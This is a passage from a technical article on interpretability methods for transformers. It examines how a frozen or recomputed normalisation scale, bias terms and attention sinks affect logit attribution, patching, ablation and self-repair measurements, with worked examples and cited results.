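Removing the component lowers the first logit by 0.40 if the scale is frozen, but by only 0.245 if the scale is recomputed. Recomputing the scale enlarges the rest of the stream, which offsets 39 per cent of the loss. It also raises the second logit by 0.232, although the component wrote nothing to that entry.

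Freezing the scale overstates the component's effect on the first logit but understates its effect on the choice between the two tokens. The gap between their logits falls by 0.40 with the scale frozen and by 0.477 with it recomputed.

### Why a small change of scale can matter

Write $L$ for a token's logit, leaving out any constant from the final normalisation's bias, and $D$ for the component's contribution to it at the recorded scale $S$. Removing the component at that scale leaves $L - D$. If the scale then changes to $S'$, the model multiplies what is left by $S/S'$, so the logit really falls by

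$$L - \frac{S}{S'}(L - D) \;=\; D - \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)(L - D)$$

The last term is the error from freezing the scale. It equals the proportional change in the remaining contributions multiplied by the *other* components' total contribution. In the example, this is $0.387 \times 0.4 = 0.155$.

Removing one attention head from a real model barely changes the normalisation scale, but even a small change can matter because the other components together usually supply far more of the logit than the head does. Suppose a head contributes 0.3 to a logit of 15.3, and removing it lowers the scale by 1 per cent. The other components' contribution then grows from 15 to about 15.15, so the logit falls by about 0.15, half of the 0.3 it would lose if the scale were held fixed.

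Differences between logits are usually safer. If the other components favour "Mary" over "John" by 2.5, the same change of scale moves that difference by only 0.025.

### The error of direct logit attribution

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares direct logit attribution, which freezes the final normalisation scale, with the direct effect, which lets the scale change, for every attention head in GPT-2 small. It measures both on the logit of the actual next token, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile.

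The researchers summarised the gap with a single ratio:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{average of } |\text{attribution} - \text{direct effect}|}{\text{average of } |\text{direct effect}|}$$

The error was 49 per cent for the original GPT-2 small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66. It was 58 per cent for the fine-tuned control, which kept its LayerNorm, so fine-tuning alone did not make direct logit attribution more accurate. The error was zero in the LayerNorm-free model, as it must be when the divisor is a constant.

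The figure is one average divided by another, so heads and tokens with large effects dominate it. It doesn't mean that each head's attribution is wrong by half. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 1.0 and an error of 0.1, and another has a direct effect of 0.02 and an error of 0.04. The ratio of the averages is 14 per cent, while the average of the ratios is 105 per cent. The researchers chose the ratio of averages because they saw no consistent proportion between the error and the effect. For the same reason, multiplying every result by a constant can't correct direct logit attribution.

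The measurement also concerns one logit at a time. The paper's formulas do not subtract the average logit, so with an uncentred unembedding matrix, part of the error could be a shift common to all tokens, which the softmax cancels. Many published analyses use the difference between two logits, where the error should usually be smaller for the reason above. The 49 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that direct logit attribution poorly estimates what happens to a single logit when a head is removed, but weaker evidence against a finding that a head favours one name over another.

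### LayerNorm's gradient

Some methods estimate the effect of a change from the model's gradient and never carry out the change. For these methods it matters how normalisation responds to a small push. Let $N(x) = x/\lVert x \rVert$, as in the example, and move $x$ by a small vector $h$. The numerator changes by $h$. The length changes by $x \cdot h/\lVert x \rVert$, so its reciprocal changes by $-\,x \cdot h/\lVert x \rVert^3$. Adding the two effects gives

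$$DN_x[h] = \frac{h}{\lVert x \rVert} - \frac{x\,(x \cdot h)}{\lVert x \rVert^3}$$

The first term is the result with the scale held fixed, and the second comes from the change in scale. If $h$ points along $x$, the two terms cancel, because lengthening a vector does not change its normalised version. The gradient therefore depends only on the part of $h$ perpendicular to $x$.

The same holds for full RMSNorm, apart from the small constant $\epsilon$. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, give its derivative. With $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of gains and $R(x) = \sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2/n + \epsilon}$,

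$$DN_x[h] = \Gamma\Big(\frac{h}{R(x)} - \frac{x\,(x \cdot h)}{n\,R(x)^3}\Big), \qquad DN_x[x] = \frac{\epsilon\,\Gamma x}{R(x)^3}$$

so a push along the vector has an effect in proportion to $\epsilon$, which is tiny. For LayerNorm, one subtracts the means of $x$ and $h$ first and then uses the same formula.

In the worked example, removing the component means $h = (-2, 0)$, and the first logit falls by 0.245. The gradient underestimates this fall as 0.144, and the frozen scale overestimates it as 0.40.

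The gradient is even less suitable for dividing up a logit. Multiplying it by each part of the stream gives 0.144 for the component $(2, 0)$ and $-0.144$ for the remainder $(2, 3)$. These add up to zero, although the logit is 0.8. The sum is always zero because rescaling the whole stream doesn't change the logit after normalisation, so the gradient has no component along the stream. With the scale frozen, each part contributes 0.40, and these add up to the correct logit.

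How far the vector turns also matters. Suppose the whole stream changes from $(4, 3)$ to $(-3, 4)$, which has the same length. The first logit falls by 1.4, from 0.8 to $-0.6$. The frozen scale predicts exactly this fall, because the scale did not change, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.6. At any one normalisation, a frozen scale is exact whenever the old and new vectors have the same length, however different their directions.

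### Attribution patching and relevance patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation that a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all the results together from two forward passes and one backward pass. It takes the difference between an activation's values on two inputs and multiplies it by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

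$$\text{estimated effect} = \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

The estimates are often poor for the residual stream. Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, blamed this especially on LayerNorm, which he called "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". This is plausible because patching the residual stream replaces a whole vector, and the gradient is zero along the old vector, so the estimate leaves out any part of the change in that direction.

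If LayerNorm were the main cause of attribution patching's errors, the method should work better in a model without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested this in GPT-2 small, the control and the LayerNorm-free version by patching the residual stream before each layer. It used 480 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts of the "John and Mary went to the shops" kind. For each layer, the paper adds up the absolute errors across token positions in the control and subtracts the same sum for the LayerNorm-free model, so a positive result means that removing LayerNorm helped. The result averaged $-0.026$ across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement. The paper concludes that the other non-linear steps in a transformer probably cause the errors.

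A method that changes the backward pass has had much better results. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes a network's output backwards and is designed to keep the total credit constant from layer to layer. Ordinary gradients do not keep it constant at a normalisation, where the credits sum to zero, as in the example above. Relevance patching (RelP) avoids this by treating the normalisation scale as a constant in the backward pass, while the forward pass still normalises as usual.

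Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well estimates from attribution patching and RelP correlated with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives the correlations for the two methods, in that order, for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs.

| Model | Attribution patching: stream | Attribution patching: attention | Attribution patching: MLP | RelP: stream | RelP: attention | RelP: MLP |
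|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.884 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

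For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was no better than guessing, and RelP was nearly perfect. The results for Qwen2 7B, the largest model, were much weaker.

Freezing the scale may not account for all of RelP's gains, because RelP changes other rules too. For the GPT-2 models it used three rules: one for normalisation, one for the GELU activation function in the MLP layers, and one for linear layers that gives the same result as the ordinary gradient. It used no special rule for attention. The gains in GPT-2 must therefore come from the normalisation rule, the GELU rule or both. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report no run that changes the normalisation rule alone, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from it.

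The GELU rule could well matter. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and RelP's GELU rule holds $\Phi(z)$ constant. If patching takes a neuron's input from 2 to 0, its output falls by 1.954. The rule predicts this exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 2.170. In other cases the gradient is closer. If the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 2.155, and the gradient predicts 2.167 while the rule predicts 1.683.

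The experiment without LayerNorm is evidence against the normalisation rule being the only reason RelP succeeds. The scale is constant in a model without LayerNorm, so the ordinary gradient already treats it correctly. If the rule alone explained RelP's success, attribution patching should have improved in that model too. But the rule may help only once the GELU errors are removed.

The two papers also measure success differently. A correlation ignores the overall size of the estimates. If the true effects are 10, 20 and 30, estimates of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with them but have large absolute errors. So RelP could put activations in the right order without predicting the size of their effects, and the LayerNorm-free test could have missed an improvement in the order.

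Some evidence points the other way. RelP helps greatly with the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which acts as an extension of the embedding. If that layer's output makes up much of the residual stream at that depth, patching it will partly move the stream along its own direction, where LayerNorm's gradient vanishes. A researcher could settle the matter with little compute by running each rule separately on GPT-2 small and running RelP on the LayerNorm-free version.

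### Self-repair through the scale

Ablation avoids the problems of gradients because it actually changes the model's activations. But the normalisation scale then changes too, so later normalisations can make up for part of what the ablation removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this on ordinary text. They ablated single heads and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own contribution:

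$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has then repaired 0.3. (Rushing and Nanda call the contribution $D$ a direct effect, but they measure it at the original scale, so it is what direct logit attribution gives.)

They had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repairing. To see whether the scale could do it too, they looked at heads in the last layer of Pythia models. Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so nothing comes after these heads except the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda derived the change in the logit:

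$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

When the scale falls, the first term magnifies the existing logit. Subtracting $\Delta D$ leaves a self-repair of $(S/S' - 1)(L + \Delta D)$. For a head replaced with zero, $\Delta D = -D$, and this self-repair equals the error of direct logit attribution described earlier, so research on self-repair and on direct logit attribution has been measuring the same quantity under different names.

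This counts as repair only if the scale falls. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M over a million tokens, keeping the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. The scale fell on 90.66 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero.

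Geometry explains most of this. When a head supports the right token, its output tends to point the same way as the outputs of other components that support it, so removing it shortens the stream. Replacing it with zero adds no length back, while an output from unrelated text has an ordinary length but is unlikely to line up with the rest of the stream. For example, if a head's output has length 1 and is at right angles to the remaining stream, of length 10, replacing it with zero lowers the scale by 0.5 per cent. Replacing it with another vector of length 1 at right angles to the remaining stream leaves the scale unchanged. Selecting tokens where the head contributes most probably exaggerates the result, because that is where its output is most likely to line up with the stream.

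Zero ablation of another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct logit, even where the head had been adding to it. The formula allows this. If the other components supply 15 and the scale falls by 3 per cent, their contribution grows by 0.46, which is more than the 0.3 lost by removing a head that supplied that amount. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the head had been lowering the correct logit.

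Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's overall share at about 30 per cent, but they describe that share in two ways. Their analysis divides the self-repair due to LayerNorm by the head's original contribution, while their introduction and discussion call it 30 per cent of the self-repair. If a head contributed 0.5 and its self-repair was 0.3, with 0.15 of that coming from the scale, LayerNorm's share would be 30 per cent by the first calculation and 50 per cent by the second.

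The calculation also caps each token's share at 0 and 100 per cent, which can turn noise into an apparent effect. Two tokens with shares of $-40$ and $+40$ per cent average zero, but after capping they average 20. Rushing and Nanda warn that the figure indicates that the effect exists but does not measure it precisely. The rest of the self-repair comes from later heads and MLP layers, including neurons that partly cancel the head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

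Despite these results, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during ablations, or at least avoiding zero ablation. They regard repair through the scale as a side effect of the arithmetic, and they want to keep the model close to states it reaches on real inputs. Their reasoning suits a study of what a head contributes, but not one of how well the model would perform without the head, since the real model would recompute the scale.

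### Finding backup heads with the scale frozen

If changes of scale interfere with the search for components that take over from others, freezing the scale should make those components easier to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Three heads called name movers contribute much of the signal for the right name to the output. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that become more active when the name movers are missing. Ablating the three name movers therefore lowers the lead of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29.

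Gong and colleagues score each head except the name movers by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the name movers are removed. To test how well this score separates the eight known backups from the other 133 heads, they calculate the chance that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen head from the other group. Guessing would give 0.5. With normalisation working as usual, the result is 0.941.

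They then recorded the scale of every LayerNorm in an intact run and reused those values in the ablated runs. As a check, they replayed the recorded values in an intact run and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. With the scales frozen, the result rose to 0.983.

The backups' growth fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so they kept 81 per cent of it. The other heads' average growth fell from about zero ($-0.001$) to $-0.030$. Changes of scale had been inflating the scores of heads in general, and the backups stood out more once that effect was removed. The backups' response is therefore mostly a real change in what they do.

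Freezing the recorded means as well gave 0.978, slightly worse than freezing the scales alone. Mean subtraction is already linear, so there is no good reason to freeze it.

A separate measurement supports the same conclusion. After the name movers were removed, the backups' total contribution to the right name's lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the other heads' total went from $-0.77$ to $+0.39$. Gong and colleagues used each run's own final scale for these totals, so some of the increase could come from rescaling. But rescaling cannot turn a negative total into a positive one, so at least some of the other heads must have changed their outputs too.

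This is the clearest case for freezing the scale, although it covers one well-studied circuit with only eight heads to find. Gong and colleagues wanted to know which heads take over, and freezing the scale removed a source of error from their answer.

### Deleting massive activations with the scale frozen

The evidence is much less clear when the deleted part makes up most of a vector's length. Massive activations are a few entries of the residual stream that are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, usually at the first token or another attention sink. Su and colleagues studied them in hybrid models, which replace most of the usual attention layers with linear attention, a kind that needs less compute.

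At the input to every full attention layer, they set the four largest entries of the first token's vector to zero. This removes the large entries and also magnifies the small ones once the vector is normalised. For example, the vector $(100, 1, 1, 1)$ has a length of just over 100, so normalising it leaves each small entry at about 0.01. If the 100 is set to zero first, each small entry becomes about 0.577, which is about 58 times as large. Any harm could come from either change.

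To separate the two, Su and colleagues repeated the deletion with the denominator frozen at its value just before the edit, so that the remaining entries did not change. They froze it only where they made the deletion and let the rest of the model run normally. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tasks of extracting fields from documents (SWDE and FDA) and two question-answering tasks (SQuAD and NQ).

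| Model | Task | Normal | Deleted, scale recomputed | Deleted, scale frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | SWDE | 30.47 | 2.34 | 29.69 |
| 340M | FDA | 38.28 | 2.34 | 7.03 |
| 340M | SQuAD | 27.34 | 10.16 | 14.84 |
| 340M | NQ | 19.53 | 3.12 | 9.38 |
| 340M | Mean | 28.91 | 4.49 | 15.23 |
| 1.3B | SWDE | 53.12 | 41.41 | 19.53 |
| 1.3B | FDA | 64.84 | 16.41 | 10.94 |
| 1.3B | SQuAD | 43.75 | 46.09 | 37.50 |
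| 1.3B | NQ | 26.56 | 11.72 | 21.09 |
| 1.3B | Mean | 47.07 | 28.91 | 22.27 |

In the smaller model, freezing the scale recovered almost all of the loss on SWDE, so nearly all of that loss had come from magnifying the other entries. On FDA, a similar task, it recovered only 13 per cent. In the larger model, freezing the scale made the mean worse and cut the SWDE score by more than half, so the smaller denominator had been reducing the damage from the deletion.

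The test used 512 inputs per model, 128 for each task, so some of the differences come from only a few answers. The larger model's score on FDA fell from 16.41 to 10.94, a difference of seven answers. Its score on SWDE fell by 28 answers, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Deleting four random entries instead barely changed either model's mean score, so the large entries matter. Su and colleagues looked for a better control, four other entries whose deletion would shorten the vector by a similar amount, but found none. The four largest alternatives typically had a combined length only 7 per cent of the target's in the smaller model and 17 per cent in the larger.

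This experiment shows that freezing the scale can move a model away from its normal states. RMSNorm ordinarily gives every vector the same length before applying the gain. With the scale frozen, the example becomes $(0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$, whose length is less than 2 per cent of the usual value. The next layer never received a vector like that in training. With the scale recomputed, the length is normal but the entries are unusual. Neither run shows how the model would behave if it had learned to do without the large entries.

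Holding the scale fixed hardly affects how unusual the next layer's input is when a component supplies 1 per cent of a vector's length. But for massive activations, the result depends so heavily on whether the scale is fixed that an experimenter who reports only one version could draw the wrong conclusion about the cause.

### Which question a frozen scale answers

A frozen scale is the right choice for dividing up the credit for a prediction. Suppose that in the first example, the stream $(4, 3)$ consists of two components that each supply $(2, 0)$ and one that supplies $(0, 3)$. Removing both copies of $(2, 0)$ takes the first logit from 0.8 to zero. Removing either one alone, with the scale recomputed, lowers it by 0.245, so the two separate ablations add up to 0.49, about 60 per cent of what the pair contributes. With the scale frozen, each copy is credited with 0.40, and the two add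 up to the full 0.8. Attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through a model with its normalisation denominators frozen, divide up credit in this way.

Recomputing the scale is the right choice for finding out what the model would do without a component, especially how confident it would be. Confidence neurons are the clearest example.

When a component is removed just before the final normalisation, an experiment that counts only correct top predictions can use either scale, because the final scale does not change the order of the logits (leaving aside the constant from LayerNorm's bias). In the example, the second token's logit ends up higher than the first's with either scale. When a component is removed earlier in the model, the choice of scale may change the top prediction, because the scale can also affect attention and neurons.

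Running an ablation with the scale held fixed and again with it recomputed takes one extra pass, and the difference between the results measures how much of the effect goes through the scale. If the difference is large, a researcher should report both results, because a single number for the component's importance can mislead. Either result is enough when the difference is small, as it is for most last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small.

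## Do biases carry information that a circuit account needs?

A bias is the same on every text, so it gives later layers no information about the current text. This is the best reason for leaving biases out of a circuit. Elhage and colleagues treated most biases as fixed additions to the logits, but not those that reach a head's queries and keys. But a circuit account should also explain why a head attends where it does and why the model ranks one token above another, and a constant can affect both.

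### Four terms in the attention score

With a query bias $b_Q$ and a key bias $b_K$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ (before division by a constant) has four terms:

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K) = W_Q x_i \cdot W_K x_j \;+\; W_Q x_i \cdot b_K \;+\; b_Q \cdot W_K x_j \;+\; b_Q \cdot b_K$$

The shortened equations keep only the first term, the content score. The second and fourth terms contain the key bias but don't depend on $j$, so for a given query they add the same number to every key's score, and the softmax cancels them. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proved that the key bias is redundant for this reason, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the same argument. Setting all 9,216 key-bias parameters in GPT-2 small to zero doesn't change any of its predictions.

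The third term, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, depends on the key but not on the query, so it favours the same tokens for every query. Suppose two keys have equal content scores and query-bias terms of 0 and 2. With the bias, they receive attention of 0.12 and 0.88. Without it, they would receive 0.5 each, so an analysis that uses only the content scores misses this preference.

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) deliberately adds a learned score of this kind for each token and interprets it as a gate. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the softmax makes the weights sum to one. In the trained models, the added score approximated the average score a key received over all queries, especially in deeper layers.

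A query bias also allows the query's normalisation scale to change which key gets the most attention, which is impossible without biases. The scale divides the content scores but not the query-bias terms. Suppose two keys have content scores of 3 and 0 and query-bias terms of 0 and 2. The first key gets 73 per cent of the attention. If other components double the query's scale, the content scores become 1.5 and 0, the bias terms stay the same, and the first key's share drops to 38 per cent. An analyst who restored only the bias or only the varying scale would miss this reversal.

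The query bias is easy to restore for the first layer of a model like those of Elhage and colleagues. Restoring it adds one row, $b_Q^\top W_K W_E$, to their table of attention scores between tokens, with a number for each token in the vocabulary. If the model has a LayerNorm bias, the folded query bias, $b_Q + W_Q\beta$, should replace $b_Q$ in that row.

### Why rotary positions stop the key bias from cancelling

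Llama and many other current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score then contains a rotation matrix $R_{j-i}$ that depends on the distance between the two positions, and the key-bias terms become

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top R_{j-i}\, b_K \;+\; b_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, b_K$$

Both terms now vary with $j$, so the softmax no longer cancels them. The second gives the head a fixed preference for certain distances. For example, in a head with two-dimensional queries and keys, both biases equal to $(1, 0)$, and a rotation of 30 degrees per position, this term is 1 for the current position, 0 for the position three back and $-1$ for the position six back. The biases alone therefore give the current position 7.4 times as much weight as the position six back. The first term adds a preference over distances that depends on the query.

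Dropping the key bias doesn't change the attention weights in GPT-2, but it does in the first Qwen models, which combine rotary positions with query and key biases. It would change them in gpt-oss even without rotary positions, because the softmax there also includes a learned number, and raising all the tokens' scores equally increases their share relative to that number.

### Word frequency in the final bias

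GPT-2 has no bias on its unembedding, but the bias $\beta$ of its final LayerNorm does the same job:

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P x \;+\; W_U\beta$$

The last term is a fixed list of 50,257 numbers, one for each token. It is less flexible than a real logit bias because it comes from only 768 parameters.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that this bias mostly encodes how common each word is. They ran two sizes of BERT (a model that fills in masked words) and four sizes of GPT-2 on 5,000 sequences of web text, with and without the bias. For each model, they averaged the predictions into one distribution over the vocabulary and compared it with the word frequencies in the training data using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

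The table shows the results for GPT-2, along with the effect on perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and on MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human writing.

| GPT-2 model | KL divergence: with bias | without | Perplexity: with bias | without | MAUVE: with bias | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
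| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Removing the bias made rare words more likely and common words less likely. It raised the loss by 1.22 in GPT-2 small but by only 0.06 in GPT-2 XL. The bias matters most in GPT-2 small, which is also the model that circuit researchers study most.

In both sizes of BERT, removing the same LayerNorm bias raised the divergence from about 0.2 to 0.39. Removing BERT's logit bias raised it only to 0.23, although that bias would seem the natural place to store word frequencies.

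Two further results support the word-frequency interpretation. The values of $W_U\beta$ in GPT-2 small had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency in the training data (0.43 to 0.70 in the larger GPT-2 models). After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the values' correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

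They also generated text with the bias multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Without the bias, GPT-2 small produced more proper nouns, repeated itself and wrote ungrammatical sentences, possibly because punctuation had become too unlikely. Weakening the bias slightly improved the larger models' text when the sampling method ignored unlikely tokens. At 0.7 of the bias's normal strength in GPT-2 XL, MAUVE rose from 0.90 to 0.92 and the text became more varied, while perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.5. When they sampled from the whole distribution, weakening the bias made the text worse at every model size.

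When a circuit chooses between two names, the final bias adds a fixed amount to the difference between their logits. Researchers can list this amount as a separate constant in direct logit attribution, or average it out by running every prompt twice, with the names swapped the second time. A study of why the model predicts "the" in an uninformative context would need to include the bias.

The constant that the final bias adds to the logits can also make a confidence neuron change the top prediction. In the earlier two-token example, a neuron lengthened the stream and reduced the logits from 12 and 16 to 4.62 and 6.15. If the final bias adds 2 to the first token's logit, the neuron instead changes the logits from 14 and 16 to 6.62 and 6.15, so the top prediction switches from the second token to the first. As the normalisation scale grows, the prediction approaches the one that the bias alone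 would give, which in GPT-2 small favours common words. Stolfo and colleagues found that such neurons rarely change the top prediction, but they tested this in LLaMA2 7B, whose RMSNorm has no bias.

### Measuring the bias share and assigning it to inputs

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, measured how much of BERT's output vectors comes from biases. They wrote each output vector $e$ as the sum of four terms, for the input embedding, the attention layers, the MLP layers and the biases. The share of a term $c$ is

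$$\frac{e \cdot c}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

so the four shares add up to one. If $e$ is $(4, 3)$ and one term is $(2, 0)$, that term's share is 8/25, or 32 per cent. On a sample of about 900,000 tokens from European Parliament proceedings, the bias term made up as much as 23 per cent of the final vector.

The term behind that figure includes the means that LayerNorm subtracts as well as the learned biases. It also varies from token to token, because BERT is a post-norm model and every later LayerNorm divides the biases added so far by a scale that depends on the token.

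When Mickus and colleagues removed the bias term from the final vector, BERT's accuracy at guessing masked words fell from 57.33 to 32.45 per cent. New linear classifiers scored 55.69 per cent when trained on vectors with the term and 55.49 per cent when trained on vectors without it. The bias term therefore adds almost no information about the missing word to what the other terms contain. BERT's own output layer still depends on it because the two were trained together.

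Biases cause a different problem for methods that divide up a prediction among the input tokens, since a bias belongs to none of them. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split each vector inside BERT into one part per input token and followed the parts through to the output. If they left out the biases, the parts did not add up to the model's logits. They therefore divided each bias $b$ among the tokens, giving token $k$, whose part is $z_k$, the fraction

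$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_m |b \cdot z_m|}$$

For example, with a bias of $(1, 0)$ and two parts $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, the first part gets three quarters of the bias and the second gets one quarter. The sum is now right, but the division is a convention, and the second part gets some of the bias even though it points away from the bias.

To test their attributions, Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. Including the biases improved the results on this test only slightly. They argue that people still need the biases to interpret the attributions, because without them the method gave too much weight to the markers between sentences and did not correctly show which tokens counted for or against a label. Their evidence is mainly one example, in which the tokens ranked in the same order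 with or without the biases. An analyst who only wants to rank tokens loses little by leaving the biases out.

Giving the biases a separate entry would avoid the arbitrary division, but an MLP input bias would still not shift the neuron's output by a constant amount, because it is added before a non-linear function. For example, a neuron might have a bias of $-1$ and output its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the rest of the input is 3, the bias lowers the output from 3 to 2. If the rest is 0.5, the bias lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, and if the rest is negative, the bias has no effect.

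### Models without bias parameters

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that even models without biases, such as Llama, have something that behaves much like one. In a middle layer of LLaMA2 7B, the residual stream has up to four massive activations. The largest is around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values barely change from text to text.

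Sun and colleagues changed these entries in the layer where they first appear:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText: normal | set to zero | set to their means | Average task accuracy: normal | set to zero | set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

The models need the entries but make no measurable use of the variation in them, as one would expect of a bias. Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no harm. (Some of the damage may come from normalisation, since deleting the largest entries of a vector magnifies the others.)

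The large entries turn their tokens into attention sinks. In LLaMA2 7B, the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to a head's output at every later position, in effect a constant offset. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, it performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether the value is necessary. They trained Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters and counted the heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention on average. They added an extra key that acts as an additional position a head can attend to, unlike the key bias $b_K$, which is added to every key.

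| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink at the first token | Heads with a sink at the added key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | – | 3.73 |
| Key and value | 0.04% | 72.76% | 3.72 |
| Key, with the value fixed at zero | 0.00% | 73.34% | 3.72 |
| Value added to the head's output | 17.53% | – | 3.73 |

The key absorbed the attention even though its value was zero, so its role in these models was to take up attention that would otherwise have gone to tokens with nothing useful to contribute. The constant offset was not necessary. Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which does not force the attention weights to sum to one, and the sinks almost disappeared. In a model with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.11 to 2.46 per cent, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

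Attention sinks affect what a circuit account can leave out. If a sink with a value vector close to zero takes 90 per cent of a head's attention, the contribution of everything else the head reads shrinks to a tenth of what it would be without the sink. If the sink's share depends on the query, the sink controls when the head is active. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that sink-related outliers act as "context-aware scaling factors" as evidence that sinks are implicit biases. But an analyst can't move a scaling factor into a fixed offset if it varies with context.

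Sinks can also vary with the input text, which a bias parameter cannot do. When Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA3 8B a single repeated token, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 99.02 per cent to zero. Every position then had the same massive activations, so the first no longer stood out. In GPT-2 XL, whose position vectors still mark the first token, the share fell only from 77.00 to 62.28 per cent.

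GPT-2 has bias parameters, and its attention sink depends on one of them, the query bias. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to the third term of the attention score, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$. The first MLP layer turns the first token's position vector into a few very large entries. In later heads, the query bias and key weights turn those entries into a high score for the first position for every query.

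In a test on 300 passages of 40 tokens each, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position an average of 56.3 per cent of their attention in layers 4 to 11. Setting the query biases to zero reduced this to 25.1 per cent. Replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to 1.7 per cent, while deleting the first token's own embedding made almost no difference. A circuit account of this attention sink that left out the query biases would miss more than half of the effect.

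Ran-Milo and colleagues did not identify what produces the rest of the sink. One candidate is the LayerNorm bias, which adds a constant, $W_Q\beta$, to every query. Zeroing the stored query bias leaves this part of the folded query bias in place.

They also point out that models without query biases have sinks too. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) suggests how this is possible. It proves that, in attention without normalisation, a model can recover anything query and key biases contribute from a constant direction in its input. If all the vectors share this direction, the query weights can turn it into a substitute for the missing bias. An account of the sink in GPT-2 therefore does not carry over to Llama, even though the behaviour looks the same.

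### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Sun and colleagues' two interventions gave opposite results because zero ablation removes a component's average contribution and mean ablation keeps it. Write $a(x)$ for a component's output on input $x$, and $\bar a$ for its average:

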